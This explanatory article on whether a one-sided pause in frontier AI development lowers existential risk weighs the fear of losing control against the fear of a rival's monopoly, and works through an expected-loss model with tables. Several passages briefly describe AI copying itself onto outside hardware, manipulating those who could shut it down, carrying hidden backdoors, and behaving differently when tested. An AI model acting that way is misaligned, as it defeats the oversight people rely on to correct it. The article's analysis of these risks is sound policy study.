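# Would pausing AI development alone reduce existential risk if rivals keep going?

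## What is being disputed, and what do the terms mean?

People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone often conclude that its developers should stop building it. The usual reply is that if one side stops, its rival will build it anyway. Americans who give this reply mostly have China in mind, and many add that whoever builds the most powerful AI first may hold power over everyone else permanently. The two sides disagree about the value of a unilateral pause, in which one developer or country stops or sharply slows its work on the most capable ("frontier") AI systems without a matching commitment from its rivals.

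A rival is any other actor able to keep developing such systems. It may be a foreign state or company, but it may also be a competitor in the same city, which people tend to overlook when they talk about China. If Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped tomorrow, OpenAI would be the nearest firm still developing such systems.

The question became pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI models to be improved more slowly. President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In November Trump met Xi Jinping and said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. A slowdown by one side and a shared one are therefore both now under discussion.

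### The outcomes people fear

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all the domains that matter for power and wealth. Definitions vary slightly. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition, concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, records two usages, one for AI that beats the brightest humans in every field and a stronger one for AI that beats humanity's combined intelligence. The choice of definition matters little here, because a machine that far outdid people at research, engineering, military planning and persuasion would raise every question in the dispute, even if it wrote poetry badly.

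One fear is loss of control, in which a superintelligence pursues aims its builders did not intend and nobody can correct it. The alignment problem is the technical problem of making a system act on its operators' goals. Amadori and colleagues describe several ways humans could lose control. A system might copy itself onto hardware its developers do not run, or manipulate the people who could switch it off. Armies and firms might also hand decisions over to AI one after another, with no visible break, because they fear competitors who hesitate less.

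The other fear concerns an obedient AI. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough to overcome all opponents and dominate the world. A lasting monopoly follows if one actor keeps control of its superintelligence and uses it to rule without effective challenge. That actor need not be a state, so a democracy that wins the race could still fall to a coup. Amadori and colleagues point out that whoever commands such a system could turn it on their own government, and that an engineer might gain command by hiding a backdoor in it.

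Both fears can count as existential risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, from 2002, covers human extinction and also outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently and drastically loses its potential, though people often use the phrase to mean extinction alone. A regime that could keep the world fixed forever might qualify. This is usually called lock-in, meaning a political or moral order that nobody can change any longer. Evidence that a pause lowers the chance of extinction is therefore not enough to show that it lowers existential risk, since the same pause might raise the chance of a permanent tyranny.

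### Three doctrines

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, which helps show where the two sides disagree.

Believers in the *dominance doctrine* expect AI systems to take over the research that improves AI. The speed of progress would then depend on how good one's AI already is, so even a small lead would widen at an increasing rate until nobody could catch up. The leader would use its advantage to build weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation or defences that cancel out nuclear deterrence. At some point it could disarm everyone else with little loss to itself, shut down their AI programmes by threat or by force, and keep its position. The argument assumes that the operators of the superintelligence can keep it under control.

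Believers in the *extinction doctrine* also expect superintelligence soon, and expect automated research to speed its arrival, but they deny that anyone is on track to solve the alignment problem first. They argue that most goals such a system might have would require large amounts of energy and computing hardware, that the system would eventually divert these from human use, and that nobody could take them back. The label is a little narrow, as Amadori and colleagues admit, because they also use it for forecasts in which civilisation collapses or people live on in permanent subjugation.

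Both camps think a superintelligence could defeat any army, but they disagree about whether the people who built it would control it. Even this disagreement is smaller than it looks. Amadori and colleagues report that adherents of dominance generally accept that a superintelligence built before alignment was solved would escape its makers. They are more hopeful that a solution will arrive in time. Because the camps differ over how likely that is, one person can hold some of each view.

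The *replacement doctrine* differs from both. Its adherents expect AI to take over some or most human work, faster and at lower cost, while states, markets and the balance of power stay recognisable. They disagree about nearly everything else, with some predicting more jobs than before and others almost total unemployment. For them, a one-sided pause would mean lost income and competitiveness, and the question of existential risk does not arise.

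Amadori and colleagues concede that real people fit their scheme badly. They cite Amodei under all three headings because he wants democracies to stay ahead of China, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and wrote an essay in which AI cures diseases without upending the political order. They also reproduce a list of estimates of that chance from Wikipedia, which runs from 0 per cent (Yann LeCun) through 50 (Geoffrey Hinton) to more than 95 (Eliezer Yudkowsky). The figures do not all measure the same thing, since Amodei's includes deliberate misuse as well as loss of control. The four are not neutral observers, as two work at ControlAI, which lobbies politicians about catastrophic risks from AI, and two at Conjecture, an AI company. Still, people in either the dominance or the extinction camp could accept their account of where the two disagree.

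### What counts as a pause

The word "pause" covers proposals that differ in who stops, for how long, how completely and under what conditions. An argument that refutes one proposal may not apply to another.

A company can pause AI development alone, or a country can make all its companies pause by law. Amodei proposes something between a national halt and a world treaty. He wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments then to seek a wider understanding with authoritarian ones. That slowdown would be mutual among the democracies but one-sided toward China until Beijing joined. *Theory of Change*, by the volunteer protest and lobbying movement PauseAI, describes a pause in the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train advanced AI, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines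 from the Dutch firm ASML. PauseAI calls a stoppage by any one of the three a "unilateral supply-chain pause". It would hold back everybody who needs the chips, so the objection that rivals would keep going has much less force against it.

Proposals differ just as widely on how long a pause should last. A 2023 open letter, signed by Elon Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and others, called for a six-month pause, which AI companies did not carry out. Amodei has written that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). PauseAI Global (2026) wants a pause to last until binding international safety standards exist.

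Proposals differ in how much AI development they would stop. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft treaty in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would bar signatories from training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure the computing that goes into a model. By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount. Amodei asks for far less. He would let training continue but slow improvement enough for safety work to keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes two milder measures. A government might restrict what goes into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. Or it might make companies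 hold finished models back for longer before release, which by itself would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the company.

Proposals also differ in the conditions they set for a pause. In some, each party promises to stop if the others stop. In others, evidence of danger triggers the pause. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which its sponsors describe in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, would start a pause once government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* also describes a "regulatory pause", which would last until society had finished its political preparations, perhaps including an agency that vets new frontier models much as drug regulators vet medicines. The type of condition matters for the argument about rivals because a party that promises to stop on evidence of danger could end up pausing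 alone if no one else has made the same promise, while a party that promises to stop only when the others do could not.

Whether the leader would lose its place by pausing alone depends on its lead, meaning how many months or years its capabilities are ahead of a rival's. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by about the length of their lead before projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. But nobody has settled how much of that lead they may give up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be and getting no clear answer. She suspects that the answer in practice is always "further". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that a "lead in AI" means little until someone specifies which capabilities it covers, how large it is and how long it lasts.

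### Who wants to stop alone?

Very few people advocate pausing AI development alone, but the public argument often proceeds as though many did. Scott Alexander illustrates this with an invented dialogue in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A supporter proposes that America negotiate with China over a pause that both sides could monitor and enforce. An opponent replies that America cannot pause unilaterally, because China would destroy it. The supporter then suggests better objections: China might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, and the lost benefits or economic damage might be too great. The opponent takes up none of them and each time repeats that pausing alone would be a mistake.

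Alexander supports such negotiations, and his satire doesn't show how often the confusion occurs. The exchange of September 2026 somewhat resembled it. Amodei had asked for a slower pace and coordination. Within days Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told Reuters that there could be no moratorium without losing the edge to China (cited in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). But Johnson's worry was partly relevant, because the democracies in Amodei's plan would begin to slow before China had agreed to anything. Some opponents of a mutual pause also understand what they are opposing. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten argued that America is an open society and China a closed one, and suspected many pause advocates of working for Beijing. The commenter gave no evidence for that suspicion, but the point about openness is relevant to whether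 each side could check that the other had stopped.

Alexander challenges anyone who thinks a one-sided pause has advocates to name them. The best-known advocates of a halt mostly reject the idea. In a passage Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, denies wanting any one country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world. MIRI clearly does not expect restraint by one side to be enough. Its draft treaty is between Washington and Beijing, and other states would join later. It also authorises sanctions against outsiders who try to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on their facilities.

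PauseAI's position is more complicated. The fairest reading is that it would welcome one country pausing first but does not think that would be enough. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and that China must sign. In its proposal, PauseAI (2024) said that "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now", and singled out the United States. But in the next paragraph it conceded that no country can be expected to hold back for long while others continue, and concluded that the pause must be global. Two of its organisers, da Rui and Fournes, have since been firmer. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, they agree with company leaders "that pausing unilaterally is no long-term answer". They speak for the international body; PauseAI US is a separate organisation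 with its own leadership.

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. It has some 71,000 signatories by the petition's own count. The statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition, so a signature does not show whether the signatory wants one country to act alone. Signatories could be hoping for a treaty or for an act of Congress.

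People who openly advocate moving first mostly want something milder than a halt. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate its own companies without a Chinese agreement and probably keep its lead, because Chinese developers progress partly by following American ones. Amodei proposes that democracies slow down together, but only as much as their lead allows.

Few people propose pausing alone, but the question matters partly because a treaty can fail. If one party cheats undetected, the other is pausing unilaterally without knowing it. If a party withdraws, the other must choose between pausing alone and racing again. MIRI's draft treaty addresses both risks with short-notice inspections and a rule that a state must give twelve months' warning before it leaves. During that time, the other members may act to take away its means of building a superintelligence.

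## Does fearing extinction contradict fearing a rival's victory?

A country that ended up pausing alone, whether by choice or because a treaty had failed, would want to know whether it was achieving anything. A short argument, which sets the two fears against each other, concludes that it would not be:

1. A superintelligence either stays under its builder's control or it does not.
2. If it does not, the rival's superintelligence kills everyone, including the people who paused. Pausing alone saves nobody.
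3. If it does, the warnings of extinction were wrong, and the rival gains a lasting monopoly.
4. Pausing alone therefore never helps, and it may hand the world to the rival.

People often state the conclusion without the premises. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said opponents of American AI legislation argue that China will jump ahead if the United States slows down. He called their argument "absolutely correct", although he also worried about dangers from the AI systems themselves.

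The same reasoning can also count against racing. If a superintelligence escapes control, the winner of the race dies with everyone else. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think modern techniques do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend, so the operators' good intentions make no difference. Katja Grace, who has surveyed hundreds of AI researchers about the risks, made the point more cautiously in Time in 2023. She wrote that one party can at least get ahead and win in a classic arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

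If one accepts the premises, these are the possible outcomes:

| | Control fails | Control holds |
|---|---|---|
| One side pauses, the rival finishes | Everyone dies | The rival rules |
| Both race, the rival wins | Everyone dies | The rival rules |
| Both race, the rival loses | Everyone dies | The rival's opponent rules |

In this table, racing never comes out worse than pausing, and in one case it comes out better. The fact that racing gains nothing if control fails does not by itself count against racing, because it still gains something in another case. To show that racing is the worse choice, one must also show that it makes loss of control more likely, or that a pause makes it less likely that anybody builds a superintelligence at all.

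Grace imagines a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get across by stepping carefully. But one of them thinks that Bob might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob, so he is tempted to run and may break the ice under everybody. Whether the analogy fits depends on facts that the table leaves out. Grace lists several, including how much safety a slower pace adds, how much one party's safety work protects the others, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster.

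### Testing the premises

A superintelligence either stays under control or does not, but the outcome may vary by builder and by year, depending on how much time the builders have, how careful they are and whether they are lucky. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that developing advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. They expect a race to leave less time for alignment research and to draw money away from it. If so, a rival that would lose control of a system built in a hurry might keep control of one built under less pressure. A pause by the leader could then help even if the rival never stopped, provided the rival responded by taking more care and not simply by catching up.

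Extinction could also follow a rival's victory. In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to an imaginary nuclear fuel that becomes more profitable as it is enriched, but ignites the atmosphere at some unknown level of enrichment. If AI is like that, a rival might dominate the world for years with systems below the fatal level and then build one above it. Rendall and colleagues add that a system aligned at first may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful unaligned systems.

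The claim that everyone would die anyway has a larger gap, because it assumes that the rival is certain to finish building a superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the rival might not finish. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. The paper uses this example to explain why a state that cares above all about its own survival would go ahead. Such a state regards Chinese military dominance as being as bad as extinction, so it prefers the 10 per cent risk to the 20 per cent risk.

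The same figures favour a pause if extinction is the only concern and China would be just as likely as the United States to lose control. If the United States holds back, the chance of extinction is a tenth of China's 20 per cent chance of finishing, or 2 per cent. If it builds, the chance is 10 per cent. Pausing alone therefore removes most of the danger of extinction but brings an 18 per cent chance of Chinese dominance. Whether that is better overall depends on how bad the dominance would be. If China were certain to finish, the chance of extinction would be 10 per cent whether or not the United States paused.

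A state that stops its own programme can still withhold chips, guard its research against theft, bargain, or sabotage the rival's project. Treating "build it" and "watch the rival build it" as the only options makes the rival's success look more certain than it may be.

Many warnings about losing control of AI are estimates of probability, so humans keeping control would not prove them wrong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", as Yudkowsky and Soares report in *Making Sense of the Death Race*. Someone who sees a 30 per cent chance of losing control also sees a 70 per cent chance of keeping it, and so has good reason to think about who would be in command.

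Even then, a rival with an obedient superintelligence doesn't automatically gain a monopoly. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* lists several hidden premises in the case for racing, the first being that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy, engineers, minerals and alliances also matter. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly. A pausing state that resumed in time might also develop its own superintelligence, leaving the world with more than one.

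So the dilemma works only if the rival is certain to build superintelligence, if nothing the leader does affects whether it stays under human control, and if an obedient superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world. Someone could believe all three, but they are claims about technology and China that logic alone does not establish.

### What one person can consistently believe

Both fears come from expecting superintelligence to be very powerful. The more powerful it is, the worse it would be to lose control of it or for an enemy to have it. This helps explain why the same people often express both fears. Alexander makes the point about enemies in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, where he says that the more important one thinks AI will be, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. He also argues that safety rules would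 affect the race too little to matter.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Amodei each express both fears. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Altman named two major risks: humans losing control of AI systems, and one person or company gaining too much power. In an essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. In September he added that not building AI could place it in the hands of authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless".

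Bauschard finds a contradiction between fearing extinction and fearing a rival's victory. He asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant. This is a good question for people who take American control for granted and worry only about Chinese control, but it doesn't challenge people who doubt that either country would stay in control.

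Such a person might believe the following:

- A superintelligence built in the next few years would have a 30 per cent chance of escaping control and killing everyone.
- In the other 70 per cent of cases its builders would control it and could dominate the world.
- If the leader stopped, the rival would probably finish, but might not.
- Permanent rule by the rival would be a catastrophe, though people would still be alive.

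The claims in this list are consistent with one another, but they don't settle whether to pause alone. Someone who believed them all would want more time for alignment work, want the rival slowed down as well, and worry about giving up too much of the lead. That is roughly Amodei's programme, though one may disagree with his estimates.

The belief that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone, whoever builds it, conflicts with the belief that "we must win". If the first is true, winning nearly always means being killed by one's own machine instead of someone else's, and it's hard to see why anyone must win. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the first belief and accordingly reject the second.

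One way to defend holding both fears is to say that even if the chance of extinction is 95 per cent, it might matter a great deal who is in charge in the remaining 5 per cent, so a country might as well try to win. This is coherent only for someone who thinks that racing doesn't change the 95 per cent. If a slower pace could lower it to 90, the chance that anyone survives would double. That would be worth more than a guaranteed victory, unless life under the rival were less than half as good as life under one's own side, counting extinction as zero. A person who really believed the chance of extinction was 95 per cent would spend most of their effort on lowering it.

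People's actions give some evidence of what they believe. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI researchers who, when asked why they are building the technology, say that otherwise China will do it first, which would be even worse. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone who thought both outcomes horrible would at least raise the idea of a treaty. This is a fair test, though they acknowledge that they are guessing when they suggest the researchers' answer is mostly an excuse. Amodei now passes the test, since his plan extends to authoritarian governments.

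Some people connect the two fears by arguing that a lead over rivals makes AI development safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that the danger is greatest in a tight race, when both sides abandon caution out of fear of the other. In his view, a healthy lead would give the democracies room for error and let them "cash in" part of it (quoted in Rendall et al.) by doing extra alignment work at the critical moment.

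This view is consistent, and it implies that the leader must at some point slow down while its rival does not. Advocates of racing seldom stress this requirement, but a lead adds no safety if the leader is never willing to use it to slow down.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. It requires China to refrain from attacking while America builds, and afterwards either to give in to American threats or to be defeated with acceptable losses. It also requires a US government that would use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign of that in the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants "global AI dominance".

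### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AI as capable as humans. Katzke and Futerman identify two assumptions behind the case for a race to superintelligence. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about their own survival. Without defending either assumption, Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be ruinous, for three reasons.

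An American project to gain a decisive advantage could also provoke a war. Such an advantage would have to cancel out a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so a rival that saw the project nearing success would regard it as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres and chip factories before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly went to war, though players have nothing at stake in a game. A rival would have less reason to attack if it could steal the research, but then the American project would speed up the rival's own work.

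They see only three ways for the leader to escape this danger. The rival might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then, they argue, it isn't racing and there is no need to race against it. The leader might keep its project secret, but that is unlikely when the project needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race is so close that nobody has time for safety.

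*Loss of control.* Katzke and Futerman take no view on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it is both worse and more probable if AI can give a state a decisive advantage. It is worse because a machine that could defeat every army would by definition threaten the state that built it. It is more probable because a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, since other states would keep up or step in if AI improved gradually. In a sudden leap, control methods that worked on one system may fail on a far stronger successor, and developers have little time to invent new ones. A race adds pressure to move researchers from safety to capabilities.

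A machine that can overpower foreign armies also makes a coup at home easier, as Amadori and colleagues warned. Katzke and Futerman think a race makes this worse, because the builders would work fast and in secret, without public oversight. If Americans race to save liberal democracy, winning might end it at home. Axios reports that Amodei also lists AI companies among the risks, directly after authoritarian governments, and finds it "somewhat awkward" to say so.

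The prediction of war resembles a better-known forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states will use cyberattacks, or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure, to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines that forecast claim by claim. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. They still think either country might risk war if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis.

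If politicians are that complacent, Katzke and Futerman's second assumption fails, and they would answer that the motive for racing fails too. That doesn't seem to follow, because a state may race when it expects its rival to recognize the technology's importance soon. Aschenbrenner reasoned this way in *The Free World Must Prevail*, where he thought the Chinese Communist Party would have a clear path to catching up once it "wakes up" to the technology. The leader then has a motive to race while the rival has no motive to attack, at least for a time, so this part of the trap does not yet apply.

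The argument about control depends on a sudden leap in AI capability. Katzke and Futerman think a leader is less likely to pull away slowly, because rivals would see it coming and gradual advances tend to spread across borders. If they are right, slow progress removes much of the danger and also most of what a country could gain by winning. But if a country could gain lasting dominance slowly enough to leave time for safety, racing would be less foolish than they claim.

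The argument about power at home makes winning less valuable but not worthless. A citizen who fears a coup by an American AI company may or may not prefer that risk to near-certain rule by Beijing. The trap applies to states seeking military supremacy, but companies racing for revenue and governments that want a general lead in technology do not need to believe in a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say a country can pursue a general lead without racing to superintelligence.

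They compare racing with both sides holding back, which is the most important point for judging a unilateral pause. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but prefers to race if the other races. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore has good reason to hold back once it can check that the other is doing so, but a side that holds back alone gets the worst score.

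*The Manhattan Trap* thus argues for a verified agreement, but does not directly support pausing alone. A one-sided pause would remove the dangers of a state's own programme and perhaps some of the pressure on its rival. However, the rival could still lose control of its AI, and if its project seemed close to success, the pausing state would have a motive to attack it.

### Racing to find out

Defenders of racing reply that no government knows whether a superintelligence would obey its builders. While the evidence leaves both possibilities open, they argue, each government has to act as though control were feasible, because its choice matters only in that case. If control is impossible, everybody loses whatever that government does. Defenders also argue that, since experts cannot settle the question in advance, the only way to answer it is to build and test increasingly powerful systems,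 preferably before the rival does.

The first half of this repeats the reasoning of the table above and has the same weakness. A government's choice also matters in the wide range of cases where controlling AI is difficult but possible, because racing could itself cause disaster by making its builders, or the rival's, fail to control it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They compare several powers taking such risks at once to "global Russian roulette".

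The idea of learning by building is more plausible, up to a point, because researchers do learn from existing systems. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. But he takes this as a reason to slow down and study them.

Tests of weaker systems may also mislead. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they do. A misaligned superintelligence would have a strong incentive to behave well until nobody could correct it, and experts disagree about whether developers would notice in time. If the fatal threshold is as hard to see as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a government racing to find it might not learn where it is until after crossing it.

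Uncertainty can also favour a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which states are more inclined to race if they are certain that superintelligence is possible. Moderate doubt makes a mutual pause rational in more cases, because neither side can be sure there is a race to win. The doubt in that model is about whether anyone can build a superintelligence, not whether its builders could control it. A government that was confident superintelligence could be built, but unsure it could be controlled, would still have much of the incentive to race.

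## How can one work out whether a one-sided pause lowers the risk?

Such a government would have to weigh several probabilities together, but arguments about pausing usually cover one at a time. A small model can combine them. The model below is this reference's own illustration, and readers can replace its assumed inputs with their own.

A leader and a rival are both trying to build superintelligence, and whoever finishes first settles the outcome. If the leader pauses, the rival may or may not finish before the leader has resumed and finished. Losses run from 0, for a world in which the leader builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, to 1 for extinction. To keep things simple, the model treats every loss of control as extinction. Six numbers go into it:

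- *w* is the chance that the leader finishes first if both sides race.
- *h* is the chance that the leader loses control of a system it built in a race.
- *v* is the chance that the rival loses control if it finishes first.
- *h′* ("h-prime") is the chance that the leader loses control of a system it built after a pause.
- *r*, the completion probability, is the chance that the rival finishes before the pausing leader does.
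- *x*, the monopoly weight, is the loss if the rival finishes, keeps control and rules.

If the rival wins, it loses control with probability *v*, at a cost of 1, and keeps control with probability 1 − *v*, at a cost of *x*. The expected loss from a rival's victory, *R*, is therefore:

R = v + (1 − v) × x

The two choices then compare as follows:

Loss from racing = w × h + (1 − w) × R

Loss from pausing = r × R + (1 − r) × h′

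The loss from pausing equals *h′* when the rival has no chance of finishing and climbs in a straight line to *R* when the rival is certain to finish. As long as *R* is greater than *h′*, pausing is better when:

r < (loss from racing − h′) / (R − h′)

The right-hand side is the break-even value of *r*. Anyone who thinks the rival's chance of finishing is below this value should prefer the pause. If *R* were below *h′*, the leader's system would be more dangerous than a rival victory even after a pause, so the leader would have no reason to resume.

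In Katzke and Futerman's example, the risk of losing control is 10 per cent and the chance that China builds is 20 per cent. *w* is 1, because the United States is sure to finish if it goes ahead, and *h′* is 0, because it builds nothing if it holds back. If China is just as likely to lose control, the expected loss is 0.10 from racing and 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9*x*) from pausing. Pausing is therefore better if one thinks lasting Chinese dominance would be less than about 44 per cent as bad as extinction (*x* < 0.44).

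### Three people who disagree about the danger

The table shows the break-even values for an optimist, a moderate and a pessimist. All three think the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race (*w* = 0.8). A rival's lasting rule counts as 0.3 of an extinction in one of the last two columns and has no weight in the other.

| | h | v | h′ | Pause if r is below (x = 0.3) | Pause if r is below (x = 0) |
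|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Middle risk | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| High risk | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1 |

The moderate thinks the leader would lose control in 30 per cent of cases and the rival in 40 per cent, and expects a pause to cut the leader's risk to 10 per cent. With *x* at 0.3, the expected loss from a rival's victory is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.58. The expected loss from racing is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.356. The break-even chance of the rival finishing is (0.356 − 0.10) / (0.58 − 0.10), or about 0.53. The moderate should therefore pause even if the rival has a 50 per cent chance of finishing, though the two choices are then nearly equal (0.34 for pausing against 0.356 for racing).

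If both give the rival the same even odds, the optimist should race, because pausing would raise the expected loss from 0.11 to 0.19. The pessimist should pause, because pausing would lower it from 0.95 to 0.73.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

Break-even r = (1 − w) + w × (h − h′) / (R − h′)

Even without a pause, the rival would win the race with probability 1 − *w*, so a pause that leaves this probability unchanged doesn't help the rival. How much a pause can raise it and still lower the risk depends on the fraction at the end. The numerator is the safety the leader gains by pausing, and the denominator is how much worse a rival's victory would be than a victory by a leader who had taken the time to be careful.

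For the optimist, a pause removes 2 percentage points of risk, while the rival's victory would be worse by nearly 33 points, mostly because of the monopoly, so even a small chance that the rival finishes can outweigh the benefit. For the pessimist, the pause removes 45 points, and the rival's victory would be worse by only 46.5, since a race would nearly always end in extinction whoever won it. The pessimist therefore has little to lose by letting the rival pull ahead. Even if the rival has a 90 per cent chance of finishing, pausing still lowers the expected loss slightly, from 0.953 to about 0.92. Somebody who advocates a pause while admitting that the rival will probably continue may therefore be consistent.

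A pessimist doesn't have to be altruistic to decide against racing. *The Selfish Moratorium* models states that care only about themselves, and it allows the harm to a state from losing control of AI to exceed what the state would gain by winning. When that harm is large enough, racing is no longer in the state's own interest.

If *x* is 0, only loss of control counts, and all three people become more willing to pause. The pessimist's break-even value reaches 1 because *h* and *v* are equal, so it makes no difference who wins a race. Any pause that adds safety is then worth having unless the rival is certain to finish. If a rival's rule is considered as bad as extinction (*x* = 1), the three break-even values are about 0.22, 0.38 and 0.92. The choice of *x* therefore matters a great deal for the optimist and the moderate but very little for the pessimist.

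### A pause that nobody uses

These results depend heavily on *h′*. If the leader stops for a year and learns nothing about controlling its systems, *h′* equals *h*. The loss from racing minus *h* is then (1 − *w*) × (*R* − *h*), and dividing by *R* − *h* leaves:

r < 1 − w

When *w* is 0.8, the pause helps only if the rival's chance of finishing is below 20 per cent. This threshold is the same for optimists, moderates and pessimists, provided they think a rival's victory would be worse than the leader's. A pessimist who put the risk at 95 per cent both before and after the pause would have no more reason to stop than anyone else.

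The condition is hard to meet. A pause delays the leader, so it normally makes the rival more likely to finish first than during the race. For *r* to fall below 1 − *w*, the rival would have to slow down too, either because it had relied on the leader's work or because it chose to follow the leader's example. Otherwise an unused pause only changes who builds the dangerous system, probably for the worse.

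The amount of safety a pause adds is thus as important as what the rival does, and advocates of pausing disagree about that amount. The essay *Pause from behind* describes how a leader and a laggard might each gain by stopping, but its author mostly disowned the argument in May 2026, partly because a short pause no longer seemed nearly enough to solve alignment. On that view, *h′* stays close to *h* unless the pause is long, and a long pause gives the rival more time.

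Timing may matter as much as length. Bostrom finds that for many settings of his own model, the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a human at most tasks, and then pause briefly before full deployment. Developers could then study the system that worries them instead of a weaker predecessor. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. In the model above, *h′* could then be higher than *h*, perhaps because the leader rushed after the pause to recover lost time. If the moderate expected the leader's risk to rise from 30 to 35 per cent after a pause, the break-even value would fall from 0.53 to about 0.03, and stopping alone would almost never make sense.

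### Where the risk figures come from

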